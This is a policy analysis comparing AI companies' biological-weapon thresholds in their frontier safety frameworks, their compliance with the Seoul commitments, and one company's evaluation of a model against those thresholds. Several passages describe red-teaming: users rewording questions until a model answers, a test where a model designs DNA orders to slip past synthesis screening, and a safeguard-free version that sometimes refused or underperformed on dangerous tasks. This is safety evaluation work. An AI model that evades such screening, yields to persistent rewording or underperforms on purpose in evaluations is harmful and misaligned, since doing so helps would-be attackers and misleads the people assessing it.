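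Google DeepMind defines the people of concern by their resources, not their training. A model reaches its "CBRN uplift 1" level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. A footnote sets the baseline as not using generative AI. This baseline can rise as ordinary search engines and databases improve, unlike one fixed to a particular year, but it excludes gains from other generative AI models, which a baseline of current tools would include.

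Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the post that announced the company's framework, named cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as the most critical risks. The framework starts from outcomes. The outcome concerning novices is the spread of known weapons of medium impact to people of low or moderate skill. In Meta's two scenarios for this outcome, small groups either acquire enough scientific and practical ability to complete complex chemical and biological work or can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. Meta (2025) withheld the individual steps for security reasons.

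A model reached Meta's highest level, Critical, only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This test is very hard to meet when several companies have similar models, because no single model is then necessary. Meta later changed the test to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

Microsoft divides people without expert training into two groups. It rates a model High if the model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science or engineering education who wants to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat. It rates a model Critical, the more dangerous level, if the model "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person.

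### Help for experts and new kinds of weapon

At the deadline, Anthropic had no threshold for models that help experts. Seven weeks later it added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its test is whether a model could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". An expert working alone is covered by neither CBRN-4, which describes states and teams, nor CBRN-3, which describes people with less training.

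OpenAI, by contrast, raised its threshold for helping experts. Under the beta, which still applied at the deadline, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. Version 2 counts such help only at the upper threshold, Critical, and only if the novel threat is "highly dangerous". OpenAI compares this to a new agent in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which could cause millions of deaths. A model that helped experts to develop a less dangerous novel threat would therefore have been High in March 2025 but would have crossed no threshold in May. Version 2 also includes one of the few thresholds that do not depend on helping a person. A model is Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

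Under Microsoft's thresholds for experts, as METR quotes them, a model is Medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, High if it gives meaningful help with a novel one, and Critical if the novel threat is highly dangerous. Meta describes one outcome in which skilled, well-resourced groups produce weapons as destructive as the worst known ones, and another in which groups with extensive resources develop new ones. G42 covers the design of novel weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage", whoever the designer is. Magic covers an expert who can make a novel threat with the model's help.

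Amazon's threshold does not cover experts at all. Google DeepMind dropped its separate level for them from version 2.0.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic must show that a model is sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. If it cannot, it treats the model as if it had crossed that threshold. The model then needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from most non-state attackers. If these are not ready, Anthropic can use temporary measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those also fail, it withdraws the model or, if the problem is security, deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of equally or more capable models until its security is good enough. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for CBRN-4 but had not yet said what they were.

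OpenAI requires security controls for a High model, and safeguards against misuse before the model is released. If a model is Critical, OpenAI halts its development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified any as of April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, so the halt may never apply in that form.

Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when tests show that a model may reach the threshold before the next round of testing. Before general release, a governance body must approve a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The company recommends protecting the model's weights at roughly the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, because it considers low-resourced actors unlikely to steal them. If safeguards are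 inadequate, the response plan "may involve" putting release or development on hold.

Meta has the simplest rules. It releases models it rates Moderate risk, does not release those it rates High, and stops developing those it rates Critical. However, it can change a Critical rating by revising the framework. While development is paused, Meta investigates whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If they would, it adds scenarios that include those obstacles and tests the model against them, after which the model can move down to High.

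Microsoft wrote in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe their own risk management, that it may deploy models rated Low or Medium with appropriate safeguards. Amazon told the OECD that it puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold. In March 2025, METR found that the Microsoft and G42 frameworks included conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon's framework included conditions only for halting deployment, Magic's only for halting development, and xAI's included neither.

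| Company and version | Who gets help | Known or novel threat | Baseline in the threshold | Word for uplift | Tiers | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | People with basic technical training; state programmes | Either | Online resources of 2023, for CBRN-3 | "Significantly assist"; "substantially uplift" | 2 | CBRN-3: ASL-3 safeguards. CBRN-4: ASL-4, not yet defined |
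| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Novices; experts | Known for novices, novel for experts | Tools of 2021, for High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | 2 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Low-resourced actors | Not specified | No generative AI | "Significantly assist" | 1 | Response plan, and an approved safety case before general release |
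| Meta 1.1, February 2025 | Low- and moderate-skilled groups; skilled groups | Both | Existing tools, including AI models | "Significant uplift"; "uniquely enable" | 3 | High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Low- and medium-skilled people; experts | Both | Public information, at the lowest tier only | "Some assistance"; "meaningful uplift" | 4 | High or Critical: further mitigation, or a halt |
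| Amazon, February 2025 | Non-experts | Not specified | Publicly available research and tools | "Material uplift" | 1 | Safeguards before deployment |
| G42, February 2025 | People with introductory biology; designers of novel weapons | Both | None | "Enabling"; "facilitating" | 1 | Enhanced safeguards, or a halt |
| Magic, July 2024 | Non-experts; experts | Pandemic agent for non-experts, novel for experts | None | "Expert-level guidance" | 1 | Strong mitigations, or a halt in development |
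| xAI draft, February 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | None | None | Example cut-offs on four tests | Heightened safeguards for dangerous requests |

### xAI's limit on answers

xAI's draft had no description of a person whom its model, Grok, must not help. It listed four biology benchmarks, each with a placeholder, "X%", and an example of what X might be. METR reproduces them alongside the scores that xAI gave for reference.

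| Benchmark | Example cut-off | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1%, average expert virologist |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2%, OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | 50% | 79%, human experts |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4%, average expert |

All four cut-offs are below the reference scores. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already scored well above the WMDP-Bio cut-off. If xAI had applied these figures to models without safeguards, any advanced model would probably have failed. They make more sense as limits on what Grok answers with its safeguards on, where a low score shows that it refuses to answer rather than that it lacks the knowledge. The draft is ambiguous, however, because xAI wrote that such benchmarks could measure both Grok's dual-use capability and its resistance to helping with violence or weapons.

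In August 2025, xAI adopted a limit of this kind in its *Risk Management Framework*. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. But in the introduction, which METR quotes, xAI said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures.

An answer rate, like a benchmark score, is easier to check than "significant" uplift. But the result depends heavily on which questions testers ask and how hard they try to get around the model's refusals. The rate also gives every answer equal weight, although one that solves a novice's main problem could matter more than twenty that repeat a textbook.

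A low answer rate may also give little protection against a persistent user. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted questions, which is within the limit, and each new wording has an independent 4% chance of success. A user who tries 50 wordings has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and monitoring might stop the user first, but the limit itself does not require xAI to measure either effect.

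The rule also falls under a different part of the Seoul commitments than the other companies' thresholds do. It tests whether safeguards work, which paragraphs III and IV cover. It does not identify the capability that makes those safeguards necessary, so it cannot show how dangerous the model would be if someone stole the weights and removed the refusals.

### Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA

Naver names biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. METR found that Naver's framework includes regular evaluations, deployment safeguards and conditions for withholding a release, but sets no capability threshold. The framework therefore does not define how much help with biological weapons would be too much.

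NVIDIA lists CBRN weapons among the potential risks of frontier models, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and unlawful discrimination on a large scale. It places each model in a risk category based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Because these categories reflect overall risk, a model could move up a category for reasons unrelated to biology.

Cohere's framework leaves out biological weapons and, as METR notes, focuses on risks to the company's business customers, for whom insecure code or a discriminatory decision is a much more likely problem than a weapon. This fits Aidan Gomez's request in Seoul to prioritize the most likely risks. That approach is a reasonable way to decide what to test first in a business product, but the Seoul thresholds were for severe risks, which may be unlikely. The approach also assumes that only Cohere's intended customers will use its models.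 Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve they assessed.

### Three invented models

The differences in wording matter only if they lead companies to different decisions. One way to find out is to put the same models through every threshold. These three are invented:

- Model A enables many novices to make and use a known biological weapon who would have failed with the tools of 2021 or 2023. Today's public tools, including other companies' AI models, already enable almost as many.
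- Model B enables experts to develop novel biological threats, but gives novices no useful help.
- Model C could help both novices and experts far more than any existing tool, but refuses almost every restricted question.

The verdicts in the table are interpretations of the published wording. The companies might decide differently, because nearly all of them left room for judgement in that wording.

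| Company | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crosses CBRN-3 | Crosses CBRN-4 only if it could transform a state programme | Crosses |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High | Critical if the threat is highly dangerous, otherwise below both thresholds | High or Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Crosses | Unclear | Crosses |
| Meta | Moderate | High or Critical if it helps well-resourced groups | Moderate if the refusals hold |
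| Microsoft | Probably below High | High or Critical | Low, read literally |
| Amazon | Does not cross | Does not cross | Crosses |
| G42 | Crosses, read literally | Crosses if the weapon is much more damaging | Crosses |
| Magic | Unclear | Crosses | Crosses |
| xAI, August 2025 rule | Depends on refusals | Depends on refusals | Acceptable |

Whether Model A crosses a company's threshold depends mostly on the baseline. Anthropic compares it with the tools of 2023 and OpenAI with those of 2021, so it crosses both thresholds. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI, so Model A also crosses that threshold, provided that generative AI is the main reason public tools have improved. Amazon counts only what the model adds to everything publicly available, which is little. Meta would reach the same result, because it compares people who use the model with a control group that has textbooks,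 the internet and existing AI models. Microsoft is harder to place because its lowest tier covers models that give only public information, but its higher tiers do not mention a baseline.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider current tools when they choose safeguards, which could narrow the gap. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has to show that attackers are very unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their abilities compared with "other available tools". Model A adds little to those tools, so Anthropic might meet that part of the standard with fairly weak safeguards. OpenAI takes into account the risk from other developers' comparable deployed models. Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that have caused no demonstrable harm. Even so, these three companies would first have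 to recognise Model A as dangerous, while Amazon and Meta would not have to.

The companies differ more over Model B, because they disagree about whether its danger counts at all. OpenAI would halt development if the threat were highly dangerous, while Amazon could release the same model without additional biological safeguards. Anthropic's assessment would depend on whether Model B could transform a state weapons programme or only help a capable individual. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether an expert with a small budget is a "low-resourced actor". Read literally, the term includes such an expert, so the model could cross a threshold that seems to have been written with amateurs in mind.

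Model B's classification also depends on the date. On the day of the deadline, it would have crossed no biological threshold at Anthropic but would have been rated at least High at OpenAI.

Model C shows whether a company measures what a model can do or what it does in use. Anthropic tests models without the training that makes them refuse, and OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, so Model C would cross both companies' thresholds. The companies could then count its refusals as a safeguard and might still release it. But if OpenAI rated the model Critical, it would stop development however reliably the model refused.

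Model C's refusals affect its risk rating under Meta's framework, because Meta asks whether it can mitigate the risk in the setting where it plans to deploy the model. Model C might be rated Moderate if Meta offered it only as a service on its own computers. But Meta planned to keep publishing the weights of its models, and it takes account of how users could enhance them after release. Anthropic warns that passing its own safeguard tests may be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights, since users can probably remove the refusals. Model C could therefore be rated High or Critical if Meta published its weights.

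Microsoft's framework is ambiguous about Model C. It rates a model Low if the model "does not respond to queries" about CBRN attacks, and Model C fits that description. But Microsoft also promises a deeper assessment of whether a model has a dangerous capability, and Model C plainly has one. xAI's rule would clearly allow Model C's release, because the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. xAI would not need to know what the model could do without its refusals.

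### The claim of a consensus

On 12 May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an "emerging industry consensus" that help for non-experts was the core biological threshold. It compared the frameworks of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also held discussions with academics, officials and others in industry, but it quoted no thresholds from non-members.

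Eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, the group of six plus G42 and Magic, had thresholds for helping novices. xAI set its limits on test scores and answers, and the other three had no biological capability threshold.

The eight companies did not set their thresholds independently, though. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Companies that borrow from one another can agree on a threshold without each having tested it. Their agreement makes the frameworks easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that novice uplift is the right threshold.

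The Forum's appendix also makes the six companies' thresholds look more alike than they are. It includes only thresholds "where there is key consensus", and omits Meta's scenarios for skilled groups and Google DeepMind's footnote on the baseline. The Forum does mention in the main text that Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cover experts. It concedes that neither the meaning of "significant" nor the right baseline is settled.

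Those two concessions make the consensus much less useful in practice. Model A clearly helps novices, which is the danger the companies are supposed to agree on, but it crosses the thresholds only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does not cross them at Amazon or Meta, and probably not at Microsoft. The undefined word also divides companies with similar baselines. The Forum says a model reaches the critical point when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need. A model that halved the time might meet that description and still fall far short of Amazon's threshold, which requires the non-expert to succeed reliably.

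The Forum also gives its threshold a more modest role than the one the companies promised in Seoul. It argues that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because people also need laboratories and materials, so companies should use the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. In Paragraph II of the commitments, the companies agreed to specify the point at which risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated. A company could agree with everything in the Forum's brief without having specified that point.

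## Which signatories met the deadline

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a safety framework by the end of February 2025, at least six of them before the Paris summit opened on 10 February. The other four frameworks date from the same month, so those companies probably met the deadline too, though xAI published only a draft. The remaining six original signatories still had no framework in December 2025, by METR's count. Two of the four companies that joined in February 2025 have published a framework.

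### Publication dates

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and two of the three had revised theirs by the deadline. Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, according to METR. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). OpenAI was still using the beta version of its framework, which was almost fourteen months old by the deadline.

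The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024, but *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, counted only four frameworks: Magic's and the three that existed before the Seoul summit. Naver may have published later that year, or its document may not have met the rubric's definition.

The other companies published their frameworks in the last days before the deadline. Meta's is dated 3 February 2025, and G42 (2025) announced its own on 6 February. Amazon's framework has no date, but its file name ends in "final-2-9", which suggests that Amazon finished it on 9 February, the day before the summit. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives only the month, as does the file name of Cohere's framework, which METR's *Common Elements* (2025) linked to in March. Meta, G42, Amazon and Microsoft connected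 their frameworks to the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft wrote that its framework "has its genesis" in them.

Magic published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it became a signatory. NVIDIA joined on 7 February 2025 and had published its framework by 26 March, when METR's comparison included it. If NVIDIA published after the summit, it is the only signatory whose first framework was late.

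| Signatory | First safety framework | Biological capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | 2024 | No |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft); August 2025 | Disputable |
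| IBM | None, but a summary of existing governance | – |
| Samsung Electronics | None, but a framework for on-device AI | – |
| Inflection AI | None by December 2025 | – |
| Mistral AI | None by December 2025 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – |
| Zhipu.ai | None by December 2025 | – |
| *Joined February 2025:* Magic | July 2024 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | By 26 March 2025 | No |
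| MiniMax | None by December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI | None by December 2025 | – |

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published frameworks by the deadline, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. Forum members had drawn up guidance on frameworks together, which they could work from. Seven of the nine American companies published, as did three of the seven companies based elsewhere.

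### How many biological thresholds were new

Ten of the original sixteen signatories published a framework. Two of those ten, Naver and Cohere, set no capability thresholds in METR's reading. Three others, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had biological thresholds before Seoul. That leaves at most five companies that set a biological threshold for the first time between the two summits: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The later signatories don't add to this count, because Magic set its threshold before it joined and NVIDIA has no capability threshold.

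xAI is the doubtful case among the five. The company did publish a document in February 2025, and the Seoul text does not require a framework to be final. OpenAI's framework was also labelled a beta, and Google DeepMind called its own "exploratory". But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had chosen their thresholds and xAI had not. Its draft gave only example figures for the biological cut-offs. Under paragraph II of the commitments, a company must "set out thresholds", and an example of a possible threshold does not do that.

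xAI's draft therefore counts as a published framework but not as a biological threshold, which leaves four new thresholds at the deadline. The count would be five under METR's classification, which includes xAI among the companies with capability thresholds. xAI did not adopt limits until August 2025, six months after the deadline, and those limits applied to its model's answers rather than its capabilities.

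### IBM and Samsung

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, leaves out IBM and Samsung. It notes that IBM summarised its existing AI governance "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks", and that Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI. However, a footnote in METR's comparison of frameworks describes both companies' documents as similar to those frameworks and published in response to the Seoul commitments.

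Including them would raise the total from ten to twelve of the original sixteen. However, the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and a summary of general governance does not meet that description. IBM may manage its ordinary AI risks well without having told anyone at what point it would consider help with a biological weapon intolerable.

Samsung's framework seems to cover systems outside the scope of its commitments. It deals with on-device AI, which has to be small enough to run on a phone or other appliance, while the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Samsung could reply that it had no systems within that scope, which is also the best defence available to the companies that published nothing.

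### Did a company without a frontier model owe a framework?

In December 2025, METR listed six signatories that had published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR gave no reasons. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, but that better explains a delay of weeks or a few months than one of ten months.

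The text partly supports the argument that companies without a frontier model owed nothing. The UK and Republic of Korea governments specified that all references to models or systems in the commitments are to frontier ones. The companies promised to develop their frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. A company that had not developed a frontier model could argue that it had nothing to demonstrate.

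This defence has several problems. The promise to publish applies to "the above organisations", which the governments named, and it has a deadline but no exemption for companies that are behind their competitors. The commitments also concern decisions that a company should make before it has a frontier model, including where to set its thresholds.

Other signatories did not wait to publish their frameworks. Meta wrote that its framework related to its "forthcoming most advanced models". Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Microsoft published a rule for which models its framework covered. The company checks any model its teams are optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model whose initial training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company with no such model could have published a similar rule and said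 that none of its models met the conditions yet. METR offers an example framework for "pre-frontier AI".

The defence is also too broad, because a definition of frontier AI that excuses every company somewhat behind the leader would have excused most of the ten that published. Naver, Cohere and G42 had much weaker claims to a frontier model than OpenAI or Google, but all three produced a framework.

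Lacking a frontier model justifies having no test results to report, but it is a poor reason for having no framework. Still, the commitments are worded too loosely for anyone to prove a breach. A company that relied on this reason could at least have said publicly that it considered itself exempt, so that readers would know it hadn't just missed the deadline.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. It noted that the problem was not specific to China, since eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour the commitment. The eight include IBM and Samsung. Seventeen Chinese developers had also made a separate set of voluntary safety commitments at home, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as a similar initiative. They promised to define realistic baselines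 for safety risks and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. But a company can set such a baseline without disclosing it, whereas the Seoul commitments require publication.

It is unclear whether any of the six has published a framework since December 2025. New laws and codes could lead companies to write frameworks, but not always to publish them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, developers that sign give the EU's AI Office their full framework and publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European developer such as Mistral could therefore satisfy the code with an unpublished framework. Such a framework would be useful to regulators but would not by itself fulfil the promise made in Seoul.

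The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies in six areas of safety, ranked Mistral last. A low ranking does not show that a company has no framework, but it gives no sign that Mistral had caught up.

### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The grades reflect its opinion of the written policies and, where there was evidence, of how the companies had carried them out. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that Anthropic had received the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies had received an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment.

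These results are easy to confuse with METR's because both organisations divided the sixteen companies into groups of ten and six. METR's ten are the companies that had published a framework, while the Midas Project's ten are those that had fallen short in any respect. Meta and xAI are in both groups of ten because each published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Mistral is only in the Midas Project's ten.

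If the Midas Project counted all six companies without a framework as falling short, then four of the ten that published one also fell short. It named only two of these, Meta and xAI. The other six publishers would then have fulfilled every component, but none received an A for how well it did so. The Midas Project explained that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

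Neither count directly measures compliance on biological risk. METR's ten include Naver and Cohere, which have no biological capability threshold. The Midas Project's grades cover all severe risks, so a company could lose marks for its approach to autonomous models even if its biological threshold was sound. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments but, in a similar complaint about a non-biological risk, found it strange that the company ignored the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It also objected to the word "uniquely" in Meta's thresholds, which does affect biology.

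### Conditions in Meta's and Google's promises

Two frameworks published in the week before the summit contained conditions that are not in the Seoul text. If Meta rates a model Critical, the highest of its three risk levels, it limits access to a small number of experts and protects the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

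Meta's condition is the narrower one. It applies to security, not to the promise to stop development, which Meta made without mentioning cost. But security matters a great deal even after development stops, because anyone who stole the weights of a model that could uniquely enable a biological attack could still use it. Meta also attached the condition only to the Critical level. It promised to protect models rated High, which are less dangerous, against hacking and theft without that condition.

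No company can promise perfect security, and protection against the most capable states may be impossible at present, which justifies the words "technically feasible" in Meta's condition. "Commercially practicable" is harder to defend, because it lets Meta decide that adequate protection is possible but too expensive. In paragraph III of the commitments, the companies agreed to explain how they would keep risks within their thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If Meta could not afford such controls for a Critical model, it could delete the weights, as Anthropic's policy required in a similar situation.

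Google DeepMind's condition was much broader, since it covered adoption of the protocols as a whole. The company argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant companies apply them. For example, two companies might have models that would give a novice the same help with a biological weapon. One spends heavily to keep its model's weights from being stolen, while the other lets anyone download its weights. An attacker can use the second model, so the first company's spending prevents little harm. The first company may also fall behind its less careful competitor, which would then have more influence over how the technology develops.

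This is a reason for companies to make promises together. In Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the same terms on the same day so that each would have some assurance about the others. If every company then made its own adoption depend on the others', that assurance would disappear, and one company's failure could release all of them from their promises.

A conditional promise can still be useful if others can tell when the condition is met. But Google DeepMind did not name the companies it had in mind, describe which protocols counted as similar, or set a date for deciding. An outsider therefore could not tell in February 2025 whether the framework was in force, or whether it would be when a model reached the biological threshold. The framework met the promise to publish and contained a threshold, as paragraph II requires, but it did not firmly commit Google DeepMind to following it, which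 paragraph VI requires.

Google DeepMind removed the sentence from version 3.0 in September 2025 and wrote instead that its adoption of the safeguards "would result in effective risk mitigation for society only if" other organisations provided similar protection. The new wording keeps the argument but no longer suggests that Google might decline to adopt its own framework. Version 3.1 has the same wording.

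Under version 3.0, other companies' practices still affect how much protection the framework requires, but no longer whether Google DeepMind follows it. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind may take that into account, because releasing its own model would then probably add little risk. It may also judge its security adequate if that security matches what other companies apply to comparable models.

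Microsoft published a promise to pause that does not depend on cost or on what competitors do. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, Microsoft wrote, "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices improve. However, Microsoft itself judges what is sufficient, and it considers other available models when it measures uplift.

### Publishing a framework and following it

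The deadline applied only to publication. In paragraph VI, the companies also promised to adhere to the commitments, which is much harder to check. A few days after the Seoul announcement, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* observed that people noticed which companies had a safety plan but paid "almost no attention" to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

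A year later, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remained unclear whether companies adhered to their frameworks. Vague wording is one reason. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and concluded that such wording made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept their commitments.

Public reports of testing are one sign that a company is using its framework. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. They were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the same three that had frameworks before Seoul. Meta and xAI had published frameworks five months earlier but were not among them. Both may have run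 unreported tests, and paragraph VII allows companies to withhold hazardous details, but the public record did not show whether either company was measuring its models against its biological thresholds.

Amazon is a clearer example of a company using its new framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes how the company tested a model for all three dangers in the framework, including CBRN weapons, with benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. This is good evidence that Amazon applied its framework after publishing it, although the company set the threshold, ran the evaluation and reported the result itself.

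Whether a company has published a framework reveals little on its own, as the 2026 grades show. xAI had published one and Mistral had not, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that both received failing grades in July 2026. Meta, whose framework dates from the same month as xAI's draft, rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

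Outside reviews could settle some of the uncertainty. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission reviews of whether they complied with their frameworks. G42 announced annual external reviews and a transparency report. It credited METR and SaferAI, which produced the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, with helping to develop its framework. Amazon also thanked METR for its feedback. METR and SaferAI know the frameworks they helped with well, but their involvement means they are not entirely independent judges of them.

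In its framework, as METR quotes it, G42 describes the annual external review as a check on the framework's "adequacy" against industry standards, but in its press release the company wrote that the reviews would ensure compliance. Reviewers who checked only adequacy could conclude that G42 had set a sensible biological threshold without examining whether the company had tested any model against it.

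## How companies decide that a model has crossed the threshold

Companies judge whether a model has crossed a biological threshold using indirect evidence from several kinds of test, because the experiment that would settle the question would mean asking novices to make a real weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief calls this approach current best practice, but adds that "it remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed".

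Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) shows the process in detail. Anthropic offers this model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. By then Anthropic called its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological". CB-1 still covered giving people with basic technical training help with known weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to novel weapons.

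### What each test can show

Question benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems and includes images, expert virologists average about 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable, but its models now exceed it by so much that the result hardly helps the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

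Longer tasks test whether a model can plan a complex process from start to finish. On two such virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. In another test, the model tries to design DNA orders that would get past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, and even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic plans to stop reporting this test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

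In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. Such ratings cover the whole process, unlike benchmarks, but they come from a few people who can disagree widely about the same model.

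An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what most thresholds describe. One group works on a task with the model, a comparison group works without it, and graders score both to estimate how much the model helped. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such trials to test whether a model helps non-experts solve practical problems. The trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier.

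Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless goal. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. This is directly relevant to CB-2 because it suggests that a model can make up for much of the expertise a team lacks. But all the teams had the model, so the only evidence of what they could have done without it is the opinion of the participants, seven of nine of whom thought the task would have been impossible.

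Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards removed, for its red-teaming and CB-1 tests. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, but Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

### From scores to a decision

Mythos 5.1 exceeded most of the marks Anthropic had set for CB-1, but red-teamers found serious weaknesses. Its first plans were too optimistic, some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. It usually corrected itself when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. Novices are the least likely to notice errors, so high scores on knowledge tests probably overstate how much they would gain from the model.

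Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and "conservatively" treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still kept the additional restrictions it had introduced with the previous model on dual-use biology research, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

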